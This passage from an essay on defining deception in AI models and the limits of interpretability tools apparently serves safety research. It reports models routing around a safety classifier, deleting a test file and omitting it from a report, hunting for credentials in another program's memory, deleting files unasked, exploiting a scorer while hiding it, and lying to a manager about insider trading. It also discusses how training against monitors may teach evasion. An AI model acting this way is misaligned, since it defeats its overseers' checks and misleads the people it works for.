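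Soares replied that some researchers at major labs did propose simply penalising deception. Training a system to report its workings could fail in a similar way, because the system might understand them but not care about reporting them. Soares accepted that the question about graphs was fair.

Evidence from Claude Mythos Preview suggests that present models are often easier to read than the system in the story. Anthropic examined cases in which early versions of the model had acted destructively or broken rules, and often found that features with relevant labels were active. In one case, a safety classifier blocked the model from putting a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model wrote that the block was right, but then produced a script that let the user add the setting at launch. Features related to evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active as it wrote the plan, although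 the text mentioned none of these. But relevant features may not have been active in every case, and Soares's argument is mostly about systems that are better at combining general skills than present models.

A definition could also refer to the whole process instead of a single step. We might say a system is evading review if it would have chosen a different plan had every operator been equally careful on every day. This definition would cover the story, because the plan depends on the numbers that represent the operators' care. But to apply it, researchers would have to work out what those numbers represent. Soares thinks preventing such combinations requires this sort of detailed understanding, and that developers underestimate how much of it they need.

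### One network and many sets of features

Researchers choose how many features an autoencoder can have, and this affects which features it finds. Leask and colleagues compared eight autoencoders, with between 768 and 98,304 features, trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. They added features from larger autoencoders to smaller ones. If a smaller autoencoder then reconstructed the activations better, it had been missing something. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest autoencoder, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure".

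Larger autoencoders have a different problem, which is that they may learn combinations of properties instead of the individual properties. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder could learn six features, one for each colour and each shape, and a blue square would activate two of them. A larger one could learn nine features, one for each combination, and a blue square would activate only one. Training favours keeping few features active, so it pushes the larger autoencoder towards learning "blue square" rather than "blue" and "square".

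To test whether this happens, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 features of the first. The second autoencoder split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with E. It accounted for only 55% of the variation among the original features, so many of the splits are probably rough. The study also covered only two fairly small language models.

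Deception could split in the same way. A small autoencoder might have one feature for saying something false, while a large one might have separate features for bluffing at cards, flattering a customer and hiding a mistake in a program. Whether the model "has a deception feature" would then depend on which autoencoder was used.

If an autoencoder is too small, a definition based on its features can imply that a model isn't thinking about something when it is. Claude Mythos Preview seems to be an example. It was told to fix some failing tests without modifying any test files, but it deleted one and didn't mention this in its report. Output from a tool that turns activations into sentences suggested that the model was considering how a grader would react. Anthropic found no autoencoder feature for this. The tool can produce false details, but its descriptions were similar at so many points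 that Anthropic trusted them and suspected that the autoencoder was too small to have learned the feature.

### One behaviour and many circuits

Circuits have a similar problem, which a network with two neurons between input and output can illustrate. The network has two switches as inputs and should output 1 when exactly one of them is on. Neuron 1 counts the switches that are on. Neuron 2 doubles this count and subtracts 1, or gives 0 if the result would be negative. The output is three times neuron 1 minus twice neuron 2.

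| Switches on | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 1 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Both | 2 | 3 | 6 − 6 = 0 |

One explanation is that neuron 1 detects whether at least one switch is on (a value of 1 or more), while neuron 2 detects whether both are on (a value above 2). The network then outputs 1 if at least one switch is on but not both. We could also swap the neurons' roles, because neuron 2 is 1 or more whenever at least one switch is on, and neuron 1 is above 1 only when both are. Both explanations fit every input, but they differ on what each neuron represents.

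Here an experiment can decide between the two explanations. With one switch on, we replace neuron 2's value with 3, copied from a run with both switches on. The output becomes 3 − 6 = −3, which we can treat as "off". The first explanation predicts this, because neuron 2 would now indicate that both switches are on. The second predicts "on", because neuron 2 would still indicate that at least one switch is on and neuron 1 would still indicate that they are not both on. The second explanation is therefore wrong.

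Such experiments can leave more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a slightly larger network on the same task, with two layers of three neurons between input and output. They tested every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network. They found 85 circuits that gave every answer correctly on their own, and researchers could read each one as a combination of logical steps in about 536 ways on average. They also looked for groups of neurons that might carry out the steps of two candidate algorithms, and found 159 matches that passed every copying experiment, including some for each algorithm.

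The number of circuit explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues widened the two layers from two neurons each to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000. None of these networks had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but going beyond four tasks did not clearly reduce it further. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 circuits in the last few layers alone. Language models might be different, but Méloux and colleagues argue that someone would need to show why the problem disappears at that scale.

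A language model may also use several mechanisms for what people regard as a single task. The usual method finds one circuit per task and so assumes that the model handles every example in the same way. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits from different versions of a task can share few connections, and that a circuit found with one version may reproduce the model's behaviour poorly on another. If lying worked like this, a circuit found by studying lies about share trades might play no part in lies about software.

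Two circuits that agree on every input researchers have tried may still disagree on others, and those are often the inputs that matter most for safety. Having several explanations of the same behaviour can therefore be a problem, even if an explanation needs only to predict and control behaviour. Méloux and colleagues take seriously the view that it is harmless, and point out that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different underlying entities but make identical predictions. However, those formulations agree about every case, while the circuits may agree only on the inputs tested.

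### Mappings that do the work themselves

Researchers could write down an algorithm for deception and check whether a model carries it out, instead of looking for a circuit first. This requires mapping the model's activations to the steps of the algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex, any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for that task. The proof makes some further assumptions, mainly that each layer preserves all the information in the input and could produce any output.

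This is possible because the activations still contain the whole input, so a complicated mapping can itself calculate whatever the algorithm would have calculated. It can then set new activations that make the network give the answer the algorithm predicts.

Sutter and colleagues tried this on language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. The task was to complete a sentence in which one of two people gives something to the other, so the right answer is the recipient's name. Their algorithm checks the order in which the names appear and uses it to choose one. With a complicated mapping, models with random weights, which had learned nothing, matched the algorithm in 100% of the copying experiments. Linear mappings, which treat each step of the algorithm as a set of directions in the activations, came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model.

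If a model counts as deceptive when some mapping matches it to an algorithm for deception, the definition has to limit which mappings are allowed. Otherwise, a network with random weights might count as deceptive, and nobody could ever show that a model was free of deception.

One sensible limit is to require that a mapping work on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues tested a mapping on names that were not in its training data, it performed poorly. Another limit is to allow only linear mappings. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) supports this limit for language models, reporting no known case of a pretrained large language model with a non-linear representation of a variable that affects its behaviour. But small networks do have such representations, and researchers who search mainly with linear tools are unlikely to find them in large ones. Sutter and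 colleagues also lean towards linear representations, but admit that they can't justify this formally. Without such a justification, a definition that allows only linear mappings may be incomplete.

### What a feature's label leaves out

Even if everyone agreed on a set of features, their labels could be misleading. A feature usually gets its label from the text that activates it, and that text may be a poor guide to what the feature does.

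Anthropic tested a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. A user had asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model didn't have the credentials to sign it. When the model reported this, the user insisted that it had signed changes before. The model then searched the computer for credentials and tried to extract them from another program's memory. The feature was active at several points and peaked when the model suggested tools for reading that memory.

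Anthropic replayed the episode with this feature at different strengths. Both suppressing and amplifying it reduced the search for credentials, although one might expect amplifying it to make the model behave worse. With the feature suppressed, the model didn't consider searching the computer's memory and continued by ordinary means. With the feature amplified, it often declared the task unsafe and refused to continue.

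In some other settings, moderate amplification made misbehaviour more common, while stronger amplification led to refusals. Anthropic attributes this to the feature representing both the risky action and the idea that it is wrong. A small increase may draw the model's attention to the action, and a large one may trigger a refusal.

The feature was active when the model was searching for credentials, but it was strongest in the model that refused. This is a serious problem for any definition that treats the feature's activity as unsafe intent. To distinguish the two cases, a definition would have to specify what the feature causes in a given situation as well as what it represents.

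Emotion vectors have a similar problem. In Sofroniew and colleagues' blackmail experiments, the "calm" vector reduced harmful behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, vectors for "peaceful" and "relaxed" increased destructive actions, such as deleting files the user hadn't asked it to delete. Vectors for frustration and paranoia reduced these actions, apparently because the model reasoned before acting. The results don't contradict each other, because the models and situations were different. But a developer relying only on the first study might have made the second model more dangerous by steering it toward calm.

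### Definitions for a narrow purpose

A definition in today's terms can be good enough if its purpose is narrow. For example, Anthropic used features to monitor Claude Mythos Preview during training. It chose features for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour, and flagged transcripts in which a feature was more active than in 99% of a comparison set. An automated system based on Claude grouped the flagged transcripts and removed uninteresting groups, such as those in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. People then reviewed the most worrying groups. In one of these transcripts, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched for files that would show how its work would be scored.

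Most of the problems above matter less for this purpose. People check the results, so it doesn't matter if another set of features would have worked equally well or if the label is only roughly right. A false alarm takes some of the reviewers' time. Leask and colleagues similarly advise choosing the size of an autoencoder to suit the task.

The defence doesn't extend to certifying a model as safe. It is also weaker if the developer trains the model to keep the feature inactive. As Soares notes, training against what interpretability tools detect may teach a system to think in ways the tools can't detect. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the monitoring had revealed, but says it never used the features themselves as a training signal.

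Hendrycks and Hiscott think researchers should mostly give up on describing models in terms of neurons and circuits. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following molecules, and psychologists don't explain people neuron by neuron. A large model takes up terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to understand will leave out most of it, including unusual cases, where many of the risks are. They also point to more than a decade of disappointing results. For example, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-weight model that handled one task, and those parts worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

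Some researchers prefer to study representations, meaning patterns of activity across many neurons. They point out that models often keep much of their behaviour when entire layers are removed, which suggests that individual parts matter less than how they are organised. Researchers can also use representations to change a model's behaviour, for example to make it more honest, without knowing which circuits are responsible.

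This is a good argument against expecting a complete list of circuits, but its conclusion that the returns have been roughly nonexistent now looks too strong, because Anthropic's monitoring found real misbehaviour in 2026 using features from a sparse autoencoder. The comparison with weather also overstates the case for higher-level description. Temperature is useful for forecasting partly because physicists know how it relates to the motion of molecules, but nobody has a similar account of how deception relates to activations.

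Definitions in terms of higher-level representations, such as a representation of honesty, face the same difficulties. Researchers still find these patterns with today's methods and label them by hand, so the label "honesty" can mislead them, just as "unsafe and risky code" could. A dangerous pattern may also not match any concept they have.

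## Model concepts for which people have no word

A model-native concept is a distinction that a model represents and uses, whether or not people have a concept for it. People have a word for refusal, for example, but a switching model might recognise a company's tests by a mixture of tidiness, length and topic that has no name.

### Unnamed, learnable and ungraspable concepts

The claim that AI systems have alien concepts could mean that a model uses a distinction that nobody has named, one that people don't yet understand but could learn, or one that no person could ever grasp. If a dangerous distinction only lacks a name, researchers can coin one. If people have to learn it first, researchers can't define it in words until they do. If nobody can grasp it, researchers could define it only by the measurements that detect it.

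Games provide good evidence of concepts that people lacked but could learn. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) describes how Schut and colleagues extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters, all of whom had won a world title. Schut and colleagues looked for teachable concepts and chose pupils who were likely to learn them, so their success doesn't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts can't be taught. Nobody has identified the general idea, if there was one, behind a famous move that AlphaGo, a related program, made against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

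Evidence that a concept is ungraspable is much harder to get, because a concept that nobody has grasped so far may only need to be taught better. *Xeno-Interpretability* uses the term "xeno-representation" for a model-native distinction with no adequate counterpart available among human concepts. "Available" could mean available now or available ever. If it means now, the idea of a virus would have been xeno to a medieval doctor. The paper expresses hope for partial translation and, where possible, eventual understanding, which fits "available now" better.

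An unfamiliar combination of familiar ideas doesn't count. People understand mermaids because they understand humans and fish. The paper contrasts mermaids with whatever lies halfway between jealousy and a recursive-descent parser, a program that analyses the grammar of code. A network represents both as lists of numbers, so they have a midpoint. If the lists were (2, 0, 4) and (0, 6, 2), the midpoint would be (1, 3, 3). But we learn nothing about the model's concepts from this arithmetic unless the model does something systematic with such states.

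### Training a new word into a model

Hewitt and colleagues treat the gap between human and machine concepts as a problem of communication. They propose coining words both for human concepts that people want to teach models and for model concepts that people need to learn. A new word also makes it harder to assume that a model's concept is the same as a familiar one. In 2017, OpenAI found a single neuron, now known as the "sentiment neuron", that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. A separate word for what this neuron tracks would remind researchers that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways they haven't yet discovered.

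A language model reads each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers called an embedding. To teach a model a new word, researchers:

1. add an entry to its vocabulary, which can start with the embedding of an unrelated word;
2. use the new word in ordinary requests, such as "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", followed by "Give me a ___ answer";
3. pair each request with one response that has the quality they want and another that lacks it;
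4. adjust the numbers in the new embedding so that the model becomes more likely to give the response with the quality and less likely to give the other.

Nothing else in the model changes, so the model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent. The word comes to mean whatever distinguishes the two sets of responses. It is therefore defined by examples, although the examples are pieces of text rather than internal states.

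When the researchers asked Gemma for 400 to 600 words, or for 600 to 1,000, none of its answers to the instructions they tested met the limits. Many more did when a trained word replaced "ensure" in the request. In another experiment, Gemma had to guess the correct number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds it within 10 tries 69% of the time, but Gemma guessed 5 or 7 so often that even 100 tries gave it only about a 20% chance. A word trained on requests for a different response made its guesses much more varied and greatly improved its chances.

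People already understood length and variety, so these experiments don't show that anyone can learn a concept from a model. To test that, the researchers had Gemma score its own answers and trained a word to separate the highest-scoring answers from the lowest-scoring ones. Answers averaged 3.8 out of 5 when the prompt asked for "extremely" good ones in this sense, and 3.2 when it asked for "extremely not" good ones. When asked for a "not good" tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused, and refusals were often among its lowest-scoring answers. This tells people something about which answers Gemma scores highly, but the difference in scores is small, and "Gemma often gives refusals low scores" is easy to say in ordinary English.

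### Asking the model what the word means

A model can sometimes explain a word it has learned in this way. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained a small version of Gemma on words for seven simple qualities, such as flattery, wrong answers and single-sentence answers. On average, each word closed 92% of the gap between the model's usual answers and the training answers. For example, the model's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the single-sentence training answers averaged 1.2, and the word for that quality closed 98% of the gap.

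The researchers then asked the model what each word meant, although its training had included no descriptions of the words. To check the model's explanations, they replaced the word in requests with its explanation and measured the effect. Long descriptions, which Gemini condensed from the model's answers to a questionnaire, closed 83% of the gap on average. The model's most common one-word synonyms closed 25%.

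Some synonyms, which the researchers call "machine-only synonyms", worked for no reason that a person would recognise. Asking for a "lack" answer cut the average length of Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median from 37 sentences to 4, although that model had never been trained on the new word.

Some failures don't show in the averages. The word for using "like" very often closed 103% of the gap, but the model's description of it closed only 32%. The synonyms the model gave were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", which had almost no effect. The researchers had initialized this word with the embedding of "single", so the model was probably describing that starting point rather than the meaning the word acquired in training. A developer who asked a model to explain a more worrying concept could get a similarly irrelevant answer,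 and would need to test it in the same way.

All seven qualities have ordinary names, but a trained word can also work for a quality that people can define only by a measurement. Hewitt and colleagues tested a word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model assigns a higher probability than it assigns to a reference answer. People would struggle to say what such answers have in common. Gemma produced them 67% of the time when the prompt used the trained word, compared with 28% when the prompt gave five examples.

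For safety, the main obstacle to training new words is finding suitable examples. To train a word for a hidden goal, researchers would need responses that come from the goal and responses that don't, so they would have to tell the two apart. Labelling deception is difficult for the same reason. The model can sometimes sort the examples itself, as Gemma did when it scored its own answers, but someone still has to think of the question it uses to sort them.

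### Finding a representation without interpreting it

Researchers may be able to work with a concept that they can't put into words. *Xeno-Interpretability* distinguishes identifying a representation from interpreting it. Researchers have identified a representation when they can locate it, reproduce the conditions in which it is active, and change it with consistent effects. They have interpreted it when they can express the distinction it encodes in human concepts. If they can identify a representation but not interpret it, they can name it by its coordinates or by the procedure for finding it.

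Researchers would start from the network instead of a human concept, looking for a pattern that recurs across many prompts. They would strengthen or suppress it and record what changes. They would compare this with random changes of the same size, in case any disturbance has the same effect. They would also repeat the test on new data, because anyone who checks enough patterns will find a striking one by chance. The effect need not make sense to anyone. For example, the first and fifteenth words of an answer might both become more likely to contain the letter "a". The researchers would try to interpret the pattern only after these tests. If their labels for it kept changing while its effects stayed the same, it would be a candidate xeno-representation.

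The paper proposes this programme but doesn't carry it out, and its examples of xeno-representations are hypothetical. It does explain why researchers might have overlooked real ones. Probes need labelled examples, and researchers usually judge a feature by whether they can give it a readable label. These methods will mostly find familiar concepts even if a model has many others. The lack of known xeno-representations is therefore only weak evidence that models have none.

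Future training might make such concepts more common. AI agents that learn to cooperate only need to be understood by each other. The paper cites an experiment in which agents started with human language and drifted away from it once training rewarded only success at a task. In another, agents achieved near-perfect results using codes that people found hard to interpret. Similar training could favour internal concepts that help agents work together but have no human counterpart.

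A developer could use a concept known only by its location in the model. If strengthening an unnamed pattern makes an agent delete files it shouldn't touch, the developer can monitor or suppress the pattern without knowing what it represents. However, this works only if the harm appears in experiments. A pattern that served a hidden goal might do nothing harmful in any situation the developer tried, and without an interpretation the developer would have no reason to worry about it.

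### Counting properties and descriptions

*Xeno-Interpretability* also argues mathematically that possible concepts outnumber descriptions. It treats a property of a network as the set of internal states that have it. Suppose there are infinitely many possible states. Cantor's theorem then implies that no numbered list, even an infinite one, could include every set of states. But such a list could include every finite description, starting with the shortest, so some properties have no finite description.

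Real networks have a finite number of states, so in principle one could describe any property by listing the states that have it, but for most properties any description would be long. A network with ten activations, each either on or off, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states and 2¹⁰²⁴ properties, which is more than 10³⁰⁸. With an alphabet of 30 characters, there are fewer than 10¹⁴⁸ descriptions of up to 100 characters, so almost none of the properties can have a description that short.

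The paper acknowledges that this count doesn't show that trained models use any of the properties without short descriptions. Nearly all of those properties are arbitrary collections of states, and a similar count would apply to a pocket calculator. If a real model does use a concept, its weights must compute the distinction, so the weights are a finite description of it. That description may be billions of numbers long, so the practical question is whether there is also one that people can understand.

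### Reasons to expect shared concepts

Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi call the optimistic view the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which is roughly the conjecture that people can understand the explanations that neural networks contain. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if the conjecture is true, which makes it an assumption of the field rather than a finding. Even if it is true, people may have to learn new concepts first. Today's vocabulary would be enough only if people already had the concepts used in every explanation that matters for safety.

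The natural abstraction hypothesis, which John Wentworth developed, is a reason for optimism. Most details of a system make no difference far away from it, so a few summary quantities are enough to predict its effects there. For example, someone outside a box of gas can predict its effects from its temperature and pressure without knowing the position of every molecule. If the world generally works like this, people and AI systems that learn about it should arrive at similar summaries. Some plans for making AI safe rely on that similarity.

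Human vocabulary would be enough if people had already discovered the relevant abstractions and every dangerous property were one of them or a combination of them, but neither condition is certain to hold. Temperature, for example, was a natural abstraction long before anyone had a clear concept of it. A model may also need concepts for its own situation, such as patterns in how it is graded, which people have had little reason to develop.

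Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical representation of reality, even if they learn from different kinds of data, an idea called the Platonic representation hypothesis. Researchers test this by checking whether two models represent the same inputs as similar. *Xeno-Interpretability* reports that Gröger, Wen and Brbić corrected the similarity scores for the models' size in 2026 and found much weaker evidence of overall convergence. After the correction, the models still matched on which inputs were close neighbours. For example, two models might both place a photograph of a cat closest to other photographs of cats, but differ in how far they place cats from boats. Gröger and colleagues call this more modest view the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

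Even complete agreement between models wouldn't ensure that people have words for their concepts, because two models could share a distinction that no person makes. Human concepts would have to match the models' as well. A related hypothesis is that features shared by independently trained networks are especially likely to match responses in the human brain. If so, researchers could be more confident in their words for shared features, but a feature found in only one model could still lack a human counterpart.

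Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that people need new words for model concepts, and that larger models will not close the gap between those concepts and human ones. Models' concepts may have seemed to move closer to human ones as models approached human ability, but they are likely to move away as models surpass it. AlphaZero's chess concepts fit this prediction. The three researchers concede that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept at enough length, but they object that long descriptions are hard to use, just as it would be hard to describe a house each time instead of saying "house". Their argument supports the claim that models have concepts people could learn but have not named, but it does not show that any of these concepts are beyond human understanding.

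### Translating activations into text and back

Experiments can partly show how much of a model's activity words can capture. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents the tool that Anthropic used to turn Claude Mythos Preview's activations into sentences. A natural language autoencoder consists of two adapted copies of the model under study. One copy receives the activations from a single point in a text and describes them in up to about 500 tokens. The other is trained to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

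The researchers score the result by the share of the variation in the activations that it explains:

share explained = 1 − (reconstruction error ÷ error from always guessing the average)

If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstruction gives an error of 3, the share explained is 0.7. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

Better descriptions might capture some of the remaining 20% to 40% of the model's activity, since the current ones are short and the scores rose throughout training. A high score could also mean that the two copies had developed a private code, in which words don't have their usual meanings. To check for this, the researchers reordered the points in the descriptions, paraphrased them and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the text.

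The descriptions also have some connection to what the model does next. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose second line would normally end in "rabbit". The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They reconstructed activations from both versions of the description and added the difference to the model's own activations. About half the time, the line then ended in "mouse" or "house" instead.

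Free text can also express general ideas that a fixed set of features lacks. Anthropic trained one model to exploit flaws in the program that scored its answers and to hide that it was doing so. AI agents investigating the model with a natural language autoencoder could find the underlying cause of its behavior without seeing its training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. They had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the idea of exploiting the scoring program.

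But the descriptions contain many false details. One description of a text about Korean history included a source that the text didn't mention. Claims were more reliable when they were about general themes or recurred at several points in the text. The tool also takes a lot of computation to train. For a Gemma model with 27 billion weights, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors.

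The method is probably biased towards familiar concepts, because training starts from summaries that Claude wrote in ordinary English and a penalty helps keep the descriptions readable. If a model used a concept that has no name, the tool would probably describe it using the nearest familiar concepts, and a reader might not notice that anything was missing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also suggest that some information may be "unverbalizable". For example, a model may be unable to describe the hidden trigger for a behaviour trained into it, even though other tools can detect the trigger. The researchers don't know how much this limits their method.

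### The activity that a model is ready to report

Another Anthropic project looked for the part of a model's activity that is ready to be put into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens. It measures how a small change in the activations at one layer affects the final layer, both at the current token and at later ones. It averages these effects over 1,000 prompts:

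J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h stands for the activations at the chosen layer, and h_final for those at the last layer. Multiplying a new set of activations by J and applying the model's usual step for choosing words gives a ranked list of the words those activations tend to make the model use, now or later. Averaging over many prompts separates concepts the model could mention in many situations from words it happens to be about to write.

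Given the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 had "spider" in its list, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

In the layers where the lens works well, about 25 word directions are typically active at once. They account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations, but they strongly affect what the model can report. The researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, then replaced the representation of its choice with that of an alternative. The alternative was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they replaced only the part of the representation that the word directions could express, and in 5% when they replaced the rest, which made up about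 93% of the representation.

Much of the remaining 90% of the activity seems to concern grammar and bookkeeping rather than alien concepts, and some of it concerns things that people can easily name. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it had to keep track of how long each line was, but no numbers appeared in the lens until the researchers asked how long the line was. The model had been using an ordinary quantity in a form that wasn't ready to be output as words.

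The lens can also miss concepts because each of its directions belongs to a single token. "Prompt injection", the practice of hiding hostile instructions in material that a model reads, appears as two separate words. A concept with no word can't appear under its own name. Gurnee and colleagues don't consider the lens sufficient for safety monitoring, partly because a well-practised harmful behaviour might not involve the activity that the lens detects.

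The researchers can't make sense of some of the lists, and they don't know whether these reflect noise, concepts that need several words, or real content they fail to recognise. These lists would be a good place to try the search that *Xeno-Interpretability* proposes. If the same unreadable pattern kept recurring, and changing it had a consistent effect on the model's behaviour, noise would no longer be a good explanation.

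## Definitions that leave the details to a future science

Researchers who lack the concepts to describe a deceptive computation can still define deception now, in three ways that leave some or all of the description to a later science. A promise defines deception as whatever will count as deception under a mature account of neural networks. A role definition specifies what the internal causes of deception do and leaves open what they are made of. A definition by examples uses agreed cases of deception and leaves open what they have in common.

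### Plans that rest on a promise

Some well-known plans for making AI safe depend on concepts that nobody has yet. Evan Hubinger, who led the 2019 work on learned optimisers, proposed in 2021 that developers write a "training story" for any system they train. It contains a goal, which describes the algorithm the finished model should run, and a rationale, which explains why training would produce that algorithm rather than another that scores equally well. For an image classifier, the goal might be to recognise cats by the visual cues people use. Such a model would be harmless because it would not make plans. This story is specific enough to test, and it is partly wrong because classifiers often rely on cues that people don't use.

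Hubinger asked for an algorithm because developers have to judge what their training will produce. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he said it is hard to estimate how likely training is to produce an optimiser if you don't know what an optimiser looks like. Many plans describe the job a model should do rather than the algorithm it should run. *Evaluating OpenAI's alignment plans using training stories* reconstructs one such plan, which aims for a language model that can do alignment research and isn't goal-directed. Many algorithms could do that job, and a developer would still need a definition of "goal-directed" to know which to avoid.

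Hubinger's demand has been hard to meet. In 2023, Hubinger suggested judging companies by how well they understand their models, but admitted that it was very unclear how a company could prove its understanding. In AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), Hubinger, by then the leader of Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, discussed models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Researchers can study such models without first specifying a safe algorithm.

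John Wentworth's *The Plan − 2023 Version* proposes first clearing up basic confusions about agency and abstraction, until interpretability works reliably. Researchers would then search an AI system's own concepts for a good goal and redirect the system's planning towards it. Wentworth argues that researchers can't simply choose the units in which to describe a network, and should instead work out which ones the network and its training environment make natural. If they choose neurons or directions, and each one turns out to stand for several things, they have only guessed at the units.

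Wentworth's example of a finished concept is mutual information, which measures everything that one signal reveals about another. An engineer who finds zero correlation between a device's radio leak and a secret signal can't conclude that the secret is safe. If the signal is −1, 0 or 1 equally often and the leak is its square, the correlation is zero, yet an eavesdropper can tell whenever the signal is 0. If the mutual information is zero, no eavesdropper can learn anything about the signal from the leak by any method. A definition of deception this robust would still work if a capable system looked for ways around it.

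Progress towards such definitions has been slow. According to *The Plan − 2025 Update*, the work in 2023 and 2024 concentrated on "natural latents". A natural latent is a summary that you can recover from many separate parts of a system, and that accounts for all the information those parts contain about each other. The temperature of a gas is a rough example. You can measure it in any small region, and once you know it, measuring one region gives you no further information about a distant one. The theory helps identify which information matters at a distance, but not how a network represents that information. Wentworth's main focus in 2025 was finding where to make progress next, a search the update calls "wide open". In *Gretta Duleba's Shortform*, Duleba (2026) describes starting full-time work with Wentworth in January 2026 and spending more of the year so far on studying than on new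 ideas.

Some comments on *The Plan − 2025 Update* are sharply critical. One reader thinks the theory jumps from a few examples to a general account of abstraction, and that concepts such as love and humour may be natural only for minds built like ours. This may be less of a problem for deception, because whether a listener ends up with a false belief doesn't depend on how the deceiver's mind works. Another reader doubts that a small edit could redirect a mind's planning, since values are probably spread throughout it. That objection affects Wentworth's plan for controlling AI systems more than the search for definitions, which needs only the concepts.

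In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei hoped for a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to deceive and to seek power. He bet strongly that interpretability would get there within five to ten years, and said Anthropic's goal was to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. But doctors can recognise a tumour on a scan because other doctors have cut tumours out, examined them and compared them with the images. Researchers have no such independent way to confirm most cases of deception, so a better scanner wouldn't by itself enable them to recognise it.

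Anthropic's tools have improved since then. Anthropic says its interpretability team has moved from mapping the mechanisms inside models towards explaining real models in plain language. Its paper *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports on the auditing test in which a model had a hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits. Without access to the training data, an auditor using the tool that turns activations into text found the motive 12% to 15% of the time, while auditors without the tool found it less than 3% of the time. That is a large improvement but still far from a high probability, and the researchers knew what counted as finding the motive because they had planted it themselves.

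### Lewis's method of defining by role

The philosopher David Lewis explained in 1970 how to define new terms before anyone knows what they refer to, and applied the method to mental states in 1972. He imagines a detective who tells the guests in a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. The detective describes what each of them did but doesn't know who they are. If Plum, Peacock and Mustard turn out to be the only people who fit the story, then they are X, Y and Z.

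To define the terms of a scientific theory in this way, one writes the whole theory as a single sentence and replaces each new term with a blank. The other words stay, and people have to understand them already. The sentence then claims that some things fill the blanks:

there are X, Y and Z such that T(X, Y, Z)

Here T stands for everything the theory says about the three. Each new term refers to whatever fills its blank.

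A role definition of strategic deception could use three blanks. A model strategically deceives a listener if it has states X, Y and Z such that:

- X changes with the information the model receives about some subject, and guides what the model does about that subject;
- Y changes with the information the model receives about the listener, and predicts what the listener will conclude from a given message;
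- Z makes the model favour messages from which, according to Y, the listener will conclude something that conflicts with X, and it does so because that conclusion would help to bring about some further result;
- together, X, Y and Z cause the model to send a message that gives the listener a false belief.

X resembles a belief, Y an understanding of the listener, and Z an intention, but the definition doesn't use those words. It also doesn't mention features or circuits, so it could apply to a kind of network nobody has built yet.

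Researchers could begin to apply this definition to the portfolio model, which hid its use of an insider tip from its manager, before finding any of the three states. They could convince the model that the tip was public information, which should change X. In other runs, they could let it learn that the manager already knows about the tip, which should change Y, or that the manager doesn't mind insider trading, which removes the further result. If the model stops giving the false explanation in every case, something in it is probably playing the roles of X, Y and Z. A model with a fixed habit of citing public information would keep citing it in all of these runs.

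The definition also has to limit what counts as a state. The mathematician Max Newman made a similar point against Bertrand Russell in 1928. He argued that claiming only that relations with a certain structure hold among some objects tells us almost nothing about them, because one can always find such relations if there are enough objects. Sutter and colleagues show something similar about mappings: with a complicated enough mapping, one can find almost any algorithm in almost any network. Requiring X, Y and Z to cause the message helps, but it isn't enough if researchers can define the states in contrived ways until they appear to cause it. Researchers could also require each state to keep the same role on new subjects and with new listeners, or they could allow only linear directions, which might miss some states.

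### Roles with no filler, several fillers or a poor one

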